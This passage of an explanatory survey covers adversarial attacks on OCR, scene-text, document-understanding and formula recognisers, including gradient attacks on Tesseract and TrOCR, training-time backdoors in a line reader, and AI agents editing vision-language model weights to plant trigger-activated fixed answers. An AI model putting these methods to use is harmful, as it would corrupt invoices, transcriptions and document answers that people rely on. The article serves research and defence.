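# Adversarial attacks on formula recognition, OCR and document-understanding models

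## How machines read a page, and what an adversarial example is

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into a string of characters. An adversarial attack on OCR is a deliberate change to the image that makes a machine misread it while people still read it correctly. The same kind of attack can be used against two related tasks. Formula recognition converts an image of a printed or handwritten formula into markup, usually the typesetting language LaTeX. Document understanding extracts fields from a page, answers questions about it or recovers its structure, using the page's text, layout and appearance.

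Efforts to read print by machine go back to the 1910s (Li, Ma and colleagues, *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). Today people often act on the output without looking at the page. Companies pay the amount that software extracts from a scanned invoice, and police forces send fines based on a photographed number plate. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) list fines for the wrong cars among the consequences of misreading. A program that marks photographed homework can reject a correct answer because it misreads one digit. OCR output also goes into databases and software agents, where a corrupted transcription can affect financial or legal decisions (Sun, Li and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, 2026).

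### One invoice line, four readers

Suppose a scanned invoice contains the line "Total due 4400.00". How an attacker would make a machine misread it depends on which of four designs the machine uses.

Line recognisers have the longest history of the four. Developers train many of them with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that sums over every way of aligning a string with the slices of a text line. Other software has to find the lines first. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR system, analyses the page layout, cuts the text regions into images of single lines and scales each one to the size its recogniser expects. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) describes the convolutional recurrent neural network (CRNN), a recogniser that many later attacks targeted. Its convolutional layers turn the line image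 into a left-to-right row of feature vectors, each describing one narrow region. Recurrent layers then carry context along the row in both directions and output, for every slice, a probability for each character and for an extra "blank" symbol. The simplest decoding takes the likeliest symbol in each slice, merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "--hh-e-l-ll-oo--", where "-" is a blank, becomes "hello".

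To output "4400.00" from the invoice, the recogniser needs at least one blank slice between the two fours. If a small change to the image makes it read that slice as another 4, the fours merge and the output is "400.00", which is also an ordinary amount.

CTC readers are still in use, so attacks that work on them still matter. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system whose largest version has 34.5 million parameters and reads lines 48 pixels high. During training, a second decoder that writes one symbol at a time helps the system learn its features, but only the CTC part runs in use. On Baidu's own benchmark, the system recognised 83.2% of the text correctly, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

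The encoder-decoder is the second design. *TrOCR* (2021) built one from two pretrained Transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to relate each part of their input to the others. The system resizes the line to a square of 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches, according to *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022). An encoder converts the patches into vectors. A decoder then writes tokens, here pieces of words, one at a time, and *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes each new piece as depending on the image and on the text generated before it. In symbols, the probability of a text $y$ given an image $x$ is

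$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_k p(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, x),$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token. A wrong token thus becomes part of the context for everything after it, and a change over the first digit of the amount can disturb digits further right. Context can also repair damage: a smudged letter in "Total" leaves few plausible words. It probably helps much less with the amount, because "400.00" is as likely a string as "4400.00". Many formula recognisers have the same structure, with LaTeX commands in place of word pieces.

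A layout model takes words that an OCR engine has already transcribed, each with a bounding box, the coordinates of the rectangle around the word. For the invoice line, it receives three words and three boxes. *LayoutLM* (2019) combined a vector for each word with a vector for its position on the page, and *LayoutLMv3* (2022) brought words and image patches into one model. According to *Document AI* (2023), LayoutLMv3 is pretrained to reconstruct hidden words and patches, and to predict whether the patch belonging to a given word is hidden, which links the word to its appearance. After further training on labelled invoices, the model can tag each word, for example as "total amount".

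If the OCR engine misreads an amount as "400.00", the layout model can tag it correctly as the amount and still pass the wrong figure to the payment system. The OCR step also makes attacks harder, because it outputs finished characters, and no gradient runs back through them from the layout model to the pixels. The attacker must therefore attack the OCR engine separately, alter words or boxes, or use the image patches if the layout model takes them as input.

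Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can read the page image directly. Li and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, a learned projector maps these into the space where a language model represents words, and the language model writes its output from them. A user can ask for the whole page as markup or for just the total due. Some systems write the page in one pass. Others first divide it into regions and read each one separately, so a region missed in the first step may never be read.

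These models score well on clean pages. On version 1.6 of OmniDocBench, a benchmark of 1,651 pages, the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.58 out of 100 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.83 for a system of the same size. Li and colleagues also document a typical failure. When the image offers weak evidence, the model may follow learned patterns of language and layout and produce fluent text that is not on the page. Their survey describes a case from olmOCR 2, another page reader. A bug had kept blank pages out of its training data, and the model invented text for blank pages. Retraining without the bug left the benchmark scores unchanged, so the benchmark had not detected the fault.

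These systems already lose considerable accuracy under ordinary bad conditions. The Xiaomi report lists five specialised readers that scored between 77.10 and 85.08 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a rougher counterpart of OmniDocBench, with no attacker involved. Error figures from an attack experiment are therefore hard to interpret without the error on the untouched image and the error after random noise of the same size.

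### What counts as an attack

An altered version $x'$ of an image $x$ is an adversarial example for a model $f$ if people still read the original text $y$ in it but the model's output $f(x')$ differs from $y$. Hidden instructions that a model reads correctly and then follows are a different problem. Researchers rarely ask people to read every altered image, so they use the condition $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ as a proxy, where $D$ measures the distance between the two images and $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, limits how much the attacker may change.

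An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one, such as "400.00". For a photograph classifier the target is a single label, but for a model that reads text it is a whole string, and Song and Shmatikov note that the output has to match it in length and in every character. They still preferred targeted attacks, because an untargeted attack on ordinary prose tends to produce gibberish, which a person would notice. Errors in amounts are harder to notice, since almost any string of digits is a valid number.

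Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, which are available to anyone for an open model such as Tesseract's. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or another model as a stand-in. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, and the attacker can use small changes in the score to tell whether altering the image is helping. Sun and colleagues study a service that returns only the final text. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (2024) identifies attacking sequence models with few queries as an open problem, because these models don't give the attacker a single set of class scores to work from.

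As for the budget, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, lay out the three usual distances:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change slightly.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, and leaves the number of changed pixels unlimited.

They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly. For text the mismatch can be large. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) altered the pixels of handwritten digits by $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white. People could still read the digits easily, since each pixel mostly means "ink" or "no ink". The same change to a photograph would be obvious. Attacks on text often leave it readable but visibly altered.

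### Three gradient attacks

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The basic attacks keep the parameters fixed and adjust the pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

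Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $L$ is the loss on the correct text $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, the full budget. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target text $y'$ in the loss and subtracts the step, which makes the target more likely.

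They argue that such small steps suffice because networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes add up. *A Free Lunch?* (2026), which adapts the PP-OCRv6 recogniser to historical text, gives the recogniser's standard input as 48 by 320 pixels, or 15,360 positions. If a single linear unit took a greyscale image of that size as input, with weights all of magnitude 0.1, moving each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction would shift its output by 0.01 × 0.1 × 15,360, or about 15. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift it by about 0.12. This gap is why attacks are compared with random noise.

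Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big).$$

The image after $k$ steps is $x_k$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection that brings the result back within the budget around the original $x$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each pixel. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 3, three upward steps take a grey value of 200 (out of 255) to 203, 206 and 209, and the projection clips the last value to 208. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow curvature in the loss that a single large step would miss.

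Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They tested handwritten digits and small photographs, each with a single label, so their results don't show how thoroughly PGD searches when the output is a page of a thousand tokens.

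Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their attack looks for the smallest change that achieves the target, with no budget fixed in advance:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x + \delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The change to the image is $\delta$, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size under the chosen distance (squared in the $L_2$ version). The condition on the right keeps all $n$ pixel values valid. $Z(x')_i$ is the raw score that the model gives to class $i$, and $t$ is the target class. The function $g$ is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target, and it stops falling once the target leads by the margin $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident error. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed,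 and a search finds the smallest $c$ that works. A text reader has no single target class, so Song and Shmatikov replaced $g$ with the CTC loss for the target string.

The choice of attack can decide whether a model looks safe. On Carlini and Wagner's digit classifier, with targets picked at random, targeted FGSM succeeded for 42% of images, while repeated gradient steps and their own $L_\infty$ attack both reached 100%. Saving an image file requires rounding every pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255, which can erase very small changes, and they did this rounding before counting a success.

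All three methods need gradients. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can compute the change on their own model and hope it also fools the target. An example that fools a model it wasn't made for is said to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues observed transfer between an ordinary digit classifier and one trained to resist attack. Examples made on the ordinary model fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the hardened model fooled the ordinary one 40.9%. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. For example, the hardened digit model of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 95% against transferred ones.

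### Counting the errors

The character error rate (CER) is the number of character edits needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the characters that the reader substituted, deleted and inserted, in the cheapest combination that accounts for the difference, and $N$ is the number of characters in the true text. *Transformer-based HTR for Historical Documents* (2022) cites a CER of 2.89% for the large version of TrOCR on a standard set of English handwriting, or about one wrong character in 35. CER has no upper limit of 1. If the true text is "cat" and the reader outputs "the category", the output contains nine inserted characters, four before "cat" and five after it, and the CER is 9/3 = 3. A decoder that runs on after the end of the line can therefore push up an average all by itself.

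The word error rate applies the same formula to whole words. For "cat" it is 2, because there are two errors, one substitution and one insertion, divided by one true word.

Studies of document question answering usually report the average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for answers with small spelling differences. The Levenshtein distance, which is the edit count described above, is divided by the length of the longer string to give a value $d$ between 0 and 1. An answer scores $1 - d$ if $d$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the mean score over all questions. Formulas are harder to score because different LaTeX code can print the same formula.

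| True text | Output | CER | Word error rate | ANLS if this is the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | the category | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4400.00 | 400.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Total due 4400.00 | Total due 400.00 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The misread invoice counts as only a small error under CER and ANLS, even though the supplier receives 4,000 too little. Many attack studies therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success, and these definitions vary widely. Song and Shmatikov require the output to equal the target string, so "400.00" would be a full success for an attacker who wanted it. For untargeted attacks, Sun and colleagues require the similarity between the new output and the original one to fall to 0.05 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. "400.00" and "4400.00" have a similarity of 0.92 on that scale, so the same misreading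 would count as a failure.

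## Attacks on models that read a line of text

### Why a pasted letter fails

Older OCR programs cut a line into single characters and classify each one separately. An attacker could, in principle, prepare one altered "4" that such a program would classify as "9" and paste it into any document. In a CTC recogniser, however, the recurrent layers make the features of each character depend on the characters around it.

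Altered letters that fool a recogniser in one word may not fool it in another. Song and Shmatikov give the example of an image of "include" that is misread as "exclude" after the attacker alters only the first two letters. The same alteration may not turn "internally" into "externally". Altered whole words can also fail when pasted into another document, because the words around them are different. Song and Shmatikov derive this from the architecture and report no failure rate for pasted letters, so it is unclear how often pasting would still work. Their attack computes the change for the exact line in which it will appear, using a loss that covers the whole output string.

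### Lowering the loss of a chosen string

The CTC loss does this. For a target string $y'$ it is the negative logarithm of the string's total probability over all alignments:

$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x, y') = -\ln \sum_{\pi \in A(y')} \prod_i p_i(\pi_i \mid x),$$

where $A(y')$ is the set of alignments that give $y'$ after merging repeats and deleting blanks, and $p_i(\pi_i \mid x)$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ in slice $i$.

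Take an image only two slices wide and an alphabet of "a" and "b". In the first slice the recogniser gives "a" a probability of 0.6, "b" 0.1 and the blank 0.3. In the second slice it gives "a" 0.2, "b" 0.1 and the blank 0.7. With "-" for the blank, there are nine alignments and five possible outputs:

| Output | Alignments | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | aa, a-, -a | 0.12 + 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.60 |
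| (nothing) | -- | 0.21 |
| b | bb, b-, -b | 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.11 |
| ab | ab | 0.06 |
| ba | ba | 0.02 |

The recogniser outputs "a". The loss is 0.51 for "a" and 2.21 for "b", so an attacker who wants "b" has to make its loss lower than the loss for "a".

The gradient shows which changes most increase the probability of "b". A small increase in the probability of "b" in the first slice raises the total for "b" by 0.8 times as much, because either "b" or a blank may follow it. The same increase in the second slice raises the total by only 0.4 times as much. The blank is already the most likely symbol in the second slice and is compatible with "b", so the attack mainly needs to change the first. Suppose the altered pixels change the first slice to 0.2 for "a", 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 for the blank, and leave the second unchanged. The probability of "b" is now 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50,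 and that of "a" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.22. The loss for "b" has fallen to 0.69, and the recogniser outputs "b".

A real attacker can change these probabilities only by changing the pixels. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for every pixel, and each update to the pixels slightly changes the probabilities in every slice. Tesseract's network produces one slice for every three pixels of width and assigns probabilities to 111 symbols in each, so a line has far too many alignments to list, but a standard recursion sums their probabilities efficiently. The attacker specifies only the string, and the optimisation determines where each character goes along the line.

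Song and Shmatikov put this loss in place of Carlini and Wagner's $g$:

$$\min_{x'}\; c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(x', y') + \|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

They also use Carlini and Wagner's method of keeping pixels in their valid range, expressing each pixel in terms of the hyperbolic tangent of an unrestricted variable. *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (2018) set up nearly the same problem for photographs of words.

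### Tesseract, from single words to whole documents

This field began with a 2018 paper by Song and Shmatikov, who knew of no earlier adversarial examples against image models that output a sequence. They loaded Tesseract's public parameters into a copy of the recogniser that could compute gradients, used the copy to make altered images, and then fed those images to Tesseract 4.

They first tried to make Tesseract read words as their antonyms. They took 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", from the dictionary WordNet, allowing up to two edits for short words and up to four for the longest. They rendered the words in 16 fonts and ran 1,000 optimisation steps on each image. Averaged over the fonts, Tesseract output the exact antonym for 92.7% of the words. The rate was lowest in plain Courier, at 79.2%, and reached 96.7% in three bold fonts. Tesseract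 had read at least 96.7% of the unaltered words correctly in every font.

Random noise would hardly ever produce one particular word, so these rates don't need a noise control, but they do depend on which targets were chosen. Song and Shmatikov note that a target has to look somewhat like the original word, and their experiment doesn't show that a model could be made to read "ascend" as "invoice".

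The changes were small. The average $L_2$ distance was about 3 for most fonts, and Tesseract's pixel values run from −1 to 1. If the distances use that scale, turning three pixels from black to white would exceed the average. The attack instead makes slight changes across the word. Song and Shmatikov show examples that are easy to read, but they did not test them on human readers.

To attack a whole document, they render a clean page, find the lines that contain words from the antonym list, alter those lines and put them back. Of the 7,945 Hillary Clinton emails in one corpus, 2,207 contained at least one word from the list. One of their two examples is a NATO statement welcoming a decision to "substantially increase" American forces in Afghanistan. Tesseract transcribed "increase" as "decrease" and, in a later sentence, "increases" as "decreases". It kept the allies' own "substantial increase",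 so in the transcription the United States reduces its forces while its allies send more troops.

The other example is a dinner invitation. The attack changed the date from Tuesday, May 19 to Thursday, May 21, a request for 5 minutes to one for 50, and the sender's name from Terry to Jerry. Song and Shmatikov changed the weekday along with the date because a mismatch would reveal the attack. These are single demonstrations, with no success rate for whole documents.

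When the transcription goes straight into another program, it doesn't have to make sense to a person. Song and Shmatikov relied on this to attack text classifiers. For each word, their algorithm tries every vocabulary word within two edits and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the right answer. It makes the most damaging replacements first and stops when the classifier fails. The image attack then tries to make the OCR model output the resulting text.

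They tested two sentiment classifiers for film reviews, a simple one trained on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and a neural network trained on longer ones from IMDB. They had to change about 30% of the words in a Rotten Tomatoes review to push the score for the right answer below 0.1. For IMDB, changing 1% to 2% of the words was enough to push it below 0.01. They then made images of 250 reviews from each set that the classifiers had originally judged correctly. Tesseract produced the intended text for 92% of the Rotten Tomatoes images and 88.7% of the IMDB images. On that output, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% for Rotten Tomatoes and 0% for IMDB. Accuracy fell further than the reading rates suggest because a partly successful misreading can still fool the classifier.

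One review called a film "a whole lot of fun" and its lead one of "the world's best actors". Tesseract misread "fun" as "junk" and "world's" as "worst", and also produced some nonsense. The estimated probability that the review was positive fell from 0.91 to 0.07, though a person would see at once that the transcription was wrong. In a similar test with four newsgroup topics, 86.3% of the transcriptions were classified under the wrong topic chosen by the attacker.

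The attack is seriously limited because the altered images fooled only the recogniser they were made for. They failed on the older version of Tesseract, which cuts lines into letters, and on OCRopus, another recurrent recogniser. OCRopus turns every pixel black or white before reading, which erases nearly all of such a faint change. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) found that changes disguised as watermarks, made using a different CTC recogniser, did cause errors in Tesseract, but these were much less often the errors the attacker wanted.

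The second limit is printing. Song and Shmatikov optimised images to survive rescaling, printed them on A4 paper and scanned them at 72 dots per inch. They show one success, in which Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority". Its $L_2$ distance was 14.3, about five times that of the digital version, and the noise is plainly visible. Most such images fail because Tesseract returns nothing when an image is too noisy. It rejected a digital image of the word "implicitly" at a distance of only 2.34. To work on paper, a change must therefore survive scanning without making the image too noisy for Tesseract to accept.

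### Decoders that write one token at a time

An encoder-decoder such as TrOCR has no slices and no alignments to add up. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and writes the highest. Beerens and Higham, in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), therefore apply Carlini and Wagner's function at each position and add up the results:

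$$g(x') = \sum_k \max\Big(\max_{i \neq y'_k} Z^k_i(x') - Z^k_{y'_k}(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

$Z^k_i(x')$ is the score of token $i$ at position $k$, and $y'_k$ is the token the attacker wants there. A position adds nothing to the function once that token has the highest score. For an untargeted attack, the function is reversed, so each position contributes as long as the original token has the highest score.

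Their demonstration uses a handwritten sentence, "A robot may not injure a human being", which TrOCR transcribed with "now" in place of "not". At the start, only one position contributes to the sum, because the output already matches the target everywhere else. But once "now" replaces "not", the decoder computes the scores for "injure" with "now" as context, and if another token scores highest there, that position also contributes to the sum.

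Beerens and Higham tested the smallest version of TrOCR, with 62 million parameters, on 1,861 lines of English handwriting. They measured the size of each change as its $L_2$ norm divided by the image's. Untargeted attacks raised the average CER above 1 with changes that they describe as invisible. In one line, a change of 0.1% turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau" and "are" into "one". At 1%, the output was a string of unrelated but fairly coherent words. At 10%, where the change was visible, TrOCR output part of the alphabet and then "k /" over and over.

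The Carlini–Wagner attack did the most damage with small changes, because it concentrates on changing the model's prediction for each token. With larger changes, FGSM overtook it, but only after the CER had passed 1. At that point, most of the additional errors were insertions, so the higher CER mainly reflects longer incorrect output. The experiment has no random-noise control, which would have been useful for these untargeted errors.

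Targeted attacks succeeded much less often. Beerens and Higham picked a random position in each line and tried to make TrOCR output its tenth-ranked token there without changing the rest of the transcription. This worked on 25.7% of the lines with the Carlini–Wagner attack, 8.5% with FGSM, and 8.4% with a method that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and solves for the smallest sufficient change.

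These figures could understate or overstate the risk. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran for at most 50 steps with a fixed balance between success and the size of the change, so an attacker who ran more steps or tuned that balance would probably do better. On the other hand, its successful changes were around 0.3% of the image's norm, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is typically less than one grey level out of 255. Beerens and Higham don't mention rounding the images to whole grey levels, so some of the successful attacks might fail once the images are saved.

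An attacker can also mislead TrOCR without computing pixel gradients. *When Vision Fails* (2023) adds diacritics, such as accents, to the text before turning it into an image. It attacks a defence against deceptive Unicode characters in which a program renders the text, reads it back with TrOCR and passes the cleaned text to a translator or classifier. With a budget of five, the marks lowered the English–French translator's score from 60.9 to 24.2 and a toxic-comment classifier's score from 87.6 to 31.8. Unlike the pixel changes, the marks are visible to anyone who looks closely.

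### Text in photographs

Shop signs and number plates are harder to read than scanned pages, and the models that read them use both kinds of decoder. In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran one attack on three CTC models and two that output one character at a time. The CTC version resembles Song and Shmatikov's attack. For the other two models, the loss is the negative log probability of the target characters, each conditioned on those before it.

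They simplified both losses by treating unchanged characters as constant and working only on those that had to change. This is an approximation, because a changed character alters the context for everything after it, but it seems to have done little harm in single words, which are short. They limited the change to any pixel to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, a tenth of the full range, and searched for the best balance between the attack's success and the size of the change. In the targeted test, two characters of each word had to change to chosen ones, while in the untargeted test any error counted as a success.

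The table below gives results on seven sets of photographs and two sets of synthetic images. The last column is the average rate at which images made to fool one model also fooled the other four.

| Reader | Decoder | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | CTC | 99.6–100% | 92.3–99.8% | 22.8% |
| Rosetta | CTC | 99.2–100% | 99.7–100% | 10.2% |
| STAR-Net | CTC | 99.4–100% | 99.5–100% | 15.1% |
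| RARE | one character at a time | 99.6–100% | 99.5–100% | 12.6% |
| TRBA | one character at a time | 99.2–99.97% | 99.8–100% | 13.3% |

The true success rate of untargeted attacks on CRNN is at least as high as that of targeted ones, because any image that makes the model output a chosen wrong word also makes it output a wrong word. But on one of the synthetic sets, 100% of the targeted attacks succeeded and only 92.3% of the untargeted ones did. The gap must come from the untargeted search stopping too early or using a poor loss function, not from CRNN being more robust to untargeted attacks.

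The two designs were about equally vulnerable, so token-by-token decoding alone doesn't explain why TrOCR resisted three quarters of the targeted attacks. Other differences between the experiments could explain it. Xu and colleagues searched for a good balance for each attack, while Beerens and Higham used a fixed one. The readers Xu and colleagues attacked also choose among a small set of characters, while TrOCR chooses among a large vocabulary of word pieces, where the tenth-ranked token may look nothing like the ink. The deeper scene-text readers took more steps to fool, typically 40 to 50 for TRBA compared with about 15 for CRNN, but the attacks eventually fooled every reader.

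Transfer was weak here too. Transfer rates ranged from 6.2% for images made on Rosetta and tested on TRBA to 33.3% for images made on CRNN and tested on RARE. Images made on CRNN fooled the other models most often, even though CRNN has the simplest network of the five.

Xu and colleagues also sent 800 altered images to Baidu's commercial OCR service, which misread 21% to 27% of them. They give no error rate for the service on the untouched photographs. Some of its errors may have nothing to do with the attack, since the five research readers misread between 6% and 36% of the untouched images in these seven sets. Some "errors" may also arise because Baidu's larger alphabet distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, which may explain the capitals in "ogistIC", its reading of "logistic".

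Most of the attacks so far change a few characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Attack*, regard this as a weakness, because a dictionary or language model could repair the word. Their method attacks every character in the image. It splits the objective into smaller ones so that the altered pixels don't all gather in one place, and then coordinates the partial solutions. Attacking every character helps someone who wants to make a sign unreadable to a machine. It matters less when the aim is to change an amount or replace a word with its antonym, since no dictionary would flag the result. *FLAMA* (2026) continues the work on alignments, with a single attack for both scene-text and speech recognisers.

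Results on isolated lines don't carry over directly to models that read the whole page. In *AIRRI* (2026), GOT-OCR, a vision-language model built for full pages, had a CER of about 19% on altered line crops at a budget of 8/255, while Tesseract and the open-source reader EasyOCR had roughly 4% to 6%. On the full image, GOT-OCR's error stayed near zero. According to *AIRRI*, the model does badly on small crops because it was trained on pages, and on a page it can use the surrounding text to compensate for an altered line.

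### Attacks made during training

An attacker may also be able to tamper with the model before anyone uses it. The mildest form leaves the OCR system unchanged and poisons the models that people train on its output. Song and Shmatikov replaced some of the training reviews for a sentiment classifier with versions that Tesseract would misread, and the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews fell. The training images would look normal to anyone checking them, but the transcriptions would not, because the attack changed 87% of the words on average.

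In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains or edits a model so that it works normally unless a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Unlike the attacks above, this needs no new optimisation for each image, because the attacker can add the same trigger to any page to make the model misbehave.

Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Threats*, built a backdoor into Calamari, an open-source line reader trained with CTC. The trigger is a small patch of pixels on or just to the right of the letter "a". When the patch is present, the backdoored model outputs the "a" followed by a zero-width character, a Unicode symbol that takes up no space on the screen. A person checking the transcription sees the right words, but a program that processes the text receives an extra symbol and may fail. In earlier work that they cite, zero-width characters made Google Translate render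 "I wanna kill you" in Italian as "Ti voglio bene", an expression of affection.

They made 5,000 images of lines from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts, and replaced 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of them with images that carried the trigger and the extra character in the label. Two trigger positions, two colour schemes, five poisoning rates and three repetitions gave 60 trained models. Their success score is the average of two percentages:

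$$\text{score} = \frac{T + (100 - \text{CER})}{2},$$

where $T$ is the share of triggers that produced the invisible character. The CER, in per cent, covers the visible text in the poisoned images.

This makes the score look high. A model trained without triggers has $T = 0$ but still scores about 50 because it reads the visible text well. The best models reached about 90, which Conti and colleagues summarise as success on around 90% of the poisoned images. With a CER near zero, a score of 90 means about 80% of the triggers worked, which is still enough for an attacker who can place several on a page.

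The score rose with the poisoning rate. Conti and colleagues report a score above 80 with 40% of the samples poisoned and of 90 with more than 60%. They trained no models at those two rates, so they appear to have interpolated these thresholds from the rates they tested. At a 100% poisoning rate, every training image contained the trigger, so a model could learn to add the invisible character after any "a", with or without the patch. The error rate on clean images would reveal this. It rose slightly with the poisoning rate but stayed below 20%, which is a loose bound for typed text.

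Triggers beside the letter worked better than triggers on top of it, probably because the letter's strokes interfere with them less. Thin italic fonts were more vulnerable than bold ones, possibly for the same reason. The payload would have no effect on a program that deletes zero-width characters from English text before using it.

Poisoning rates this high suit an attacker who trains the model and offers it for download, one of the situations Conti and colleagues consider. An attacker who can only add images to another team's training data would have to use far fewer poisoned images. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a general benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models, poisons at most 5% of the data. Work specific to text recognition has been slow to follow. In the April 2025 abstract of *BadSTR*, Hu reported finding no existing studies of backdoors in scene-text readers.

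By late 2026 an attacker no longer needed to train anything. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents directly edit the weights of published vision-language models, including two that answer questions about documents, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. After the edits, a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 4 grey levels made these two models answer with a fixed string, regardless of the page or the question. The attacker would then upload the altered model to a public hub and wait for someone to use it.

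PaliGemma gave the planted answer every time on all three test sets. Qwen2-VL did so for 96% of questions about scanned documents and 78% of those about receipts. Its failures were mostly on tall, narrow receipts, where it gave a garbled version of the planted string and never the correct answer. On clean documents, the ANLS of both models changed by at most 0.002, so a buyer who tested a model on an ordinary benchmark would not notice the backdoor. But the attacker fixes the planted string when editing the model, so this backdoor is less flexible than an attack on the pixels, which can target a different amount on every invoice.

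The edits left traces in the weights. Dabholkar and colleagues gave another agent read-only access to the models, but did not let it run them or see the originals. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones by looking for unusual values concentrated in a few layers, which this kind of editing produces. The audit did not include backdoors trained in with poisoned images, like the one in Calamari, and these may spread their changes more evenly.

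## Attacks on formula recognition

Many formula recognisers have the same encoder-decoder structure as TrOCR, so attacks on token-by-token readers should in principle work on them too, but few researchers have tried. The idea goes back at least to James Wei's master's thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Adversarial examples for visual decompilers* (May 2017). In the main published experiment, *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, Yoshida, Adami and colleagues (2025) attacked the open-source recogniser pix2tex and then gave the altered images to ChatGPT.

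### Position, small marks and context

In ordinary text, the order of the characters is almost all a reader needs. In a formula, the meaning of a symbol also depends on its position relative to its neighbours, so $x^2$, $x_2$ and $x2$ mean different things although they contain the same two symbols. The files in CROHME, a collection of handwritten formulas from the competition of the same name, list each formula's symbols and the relations between them, such as "right neighbour", "superscript" and "above", according to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Qwen3-VL for Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (2026).

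A formula recogniser has to preserve the positions of symbols when it converts an image to LaTeX. Wang and Liu (2019), in *Translating Math Formula Images to LaTeX Sequences Using Deep Neural Networks*, built one whose convolutional encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, each covering 8 by 8 pixels, or roughly one character. The decoder needs a single sequence, but unrolling the grid row by row would lose track of which symbol stood above which. Wang and Liu therefore add to each vector sine and cosine values that encode its row and column. The decoder then writes LaTeX tokens one at a time, including some that have no visible symbol in the image, such as the caret that marks a superscript and the braces that group symbols. If it leaves out the caret in `x^{2}`, the result prints as $x2$, which has the correct symbols but a different meaning.

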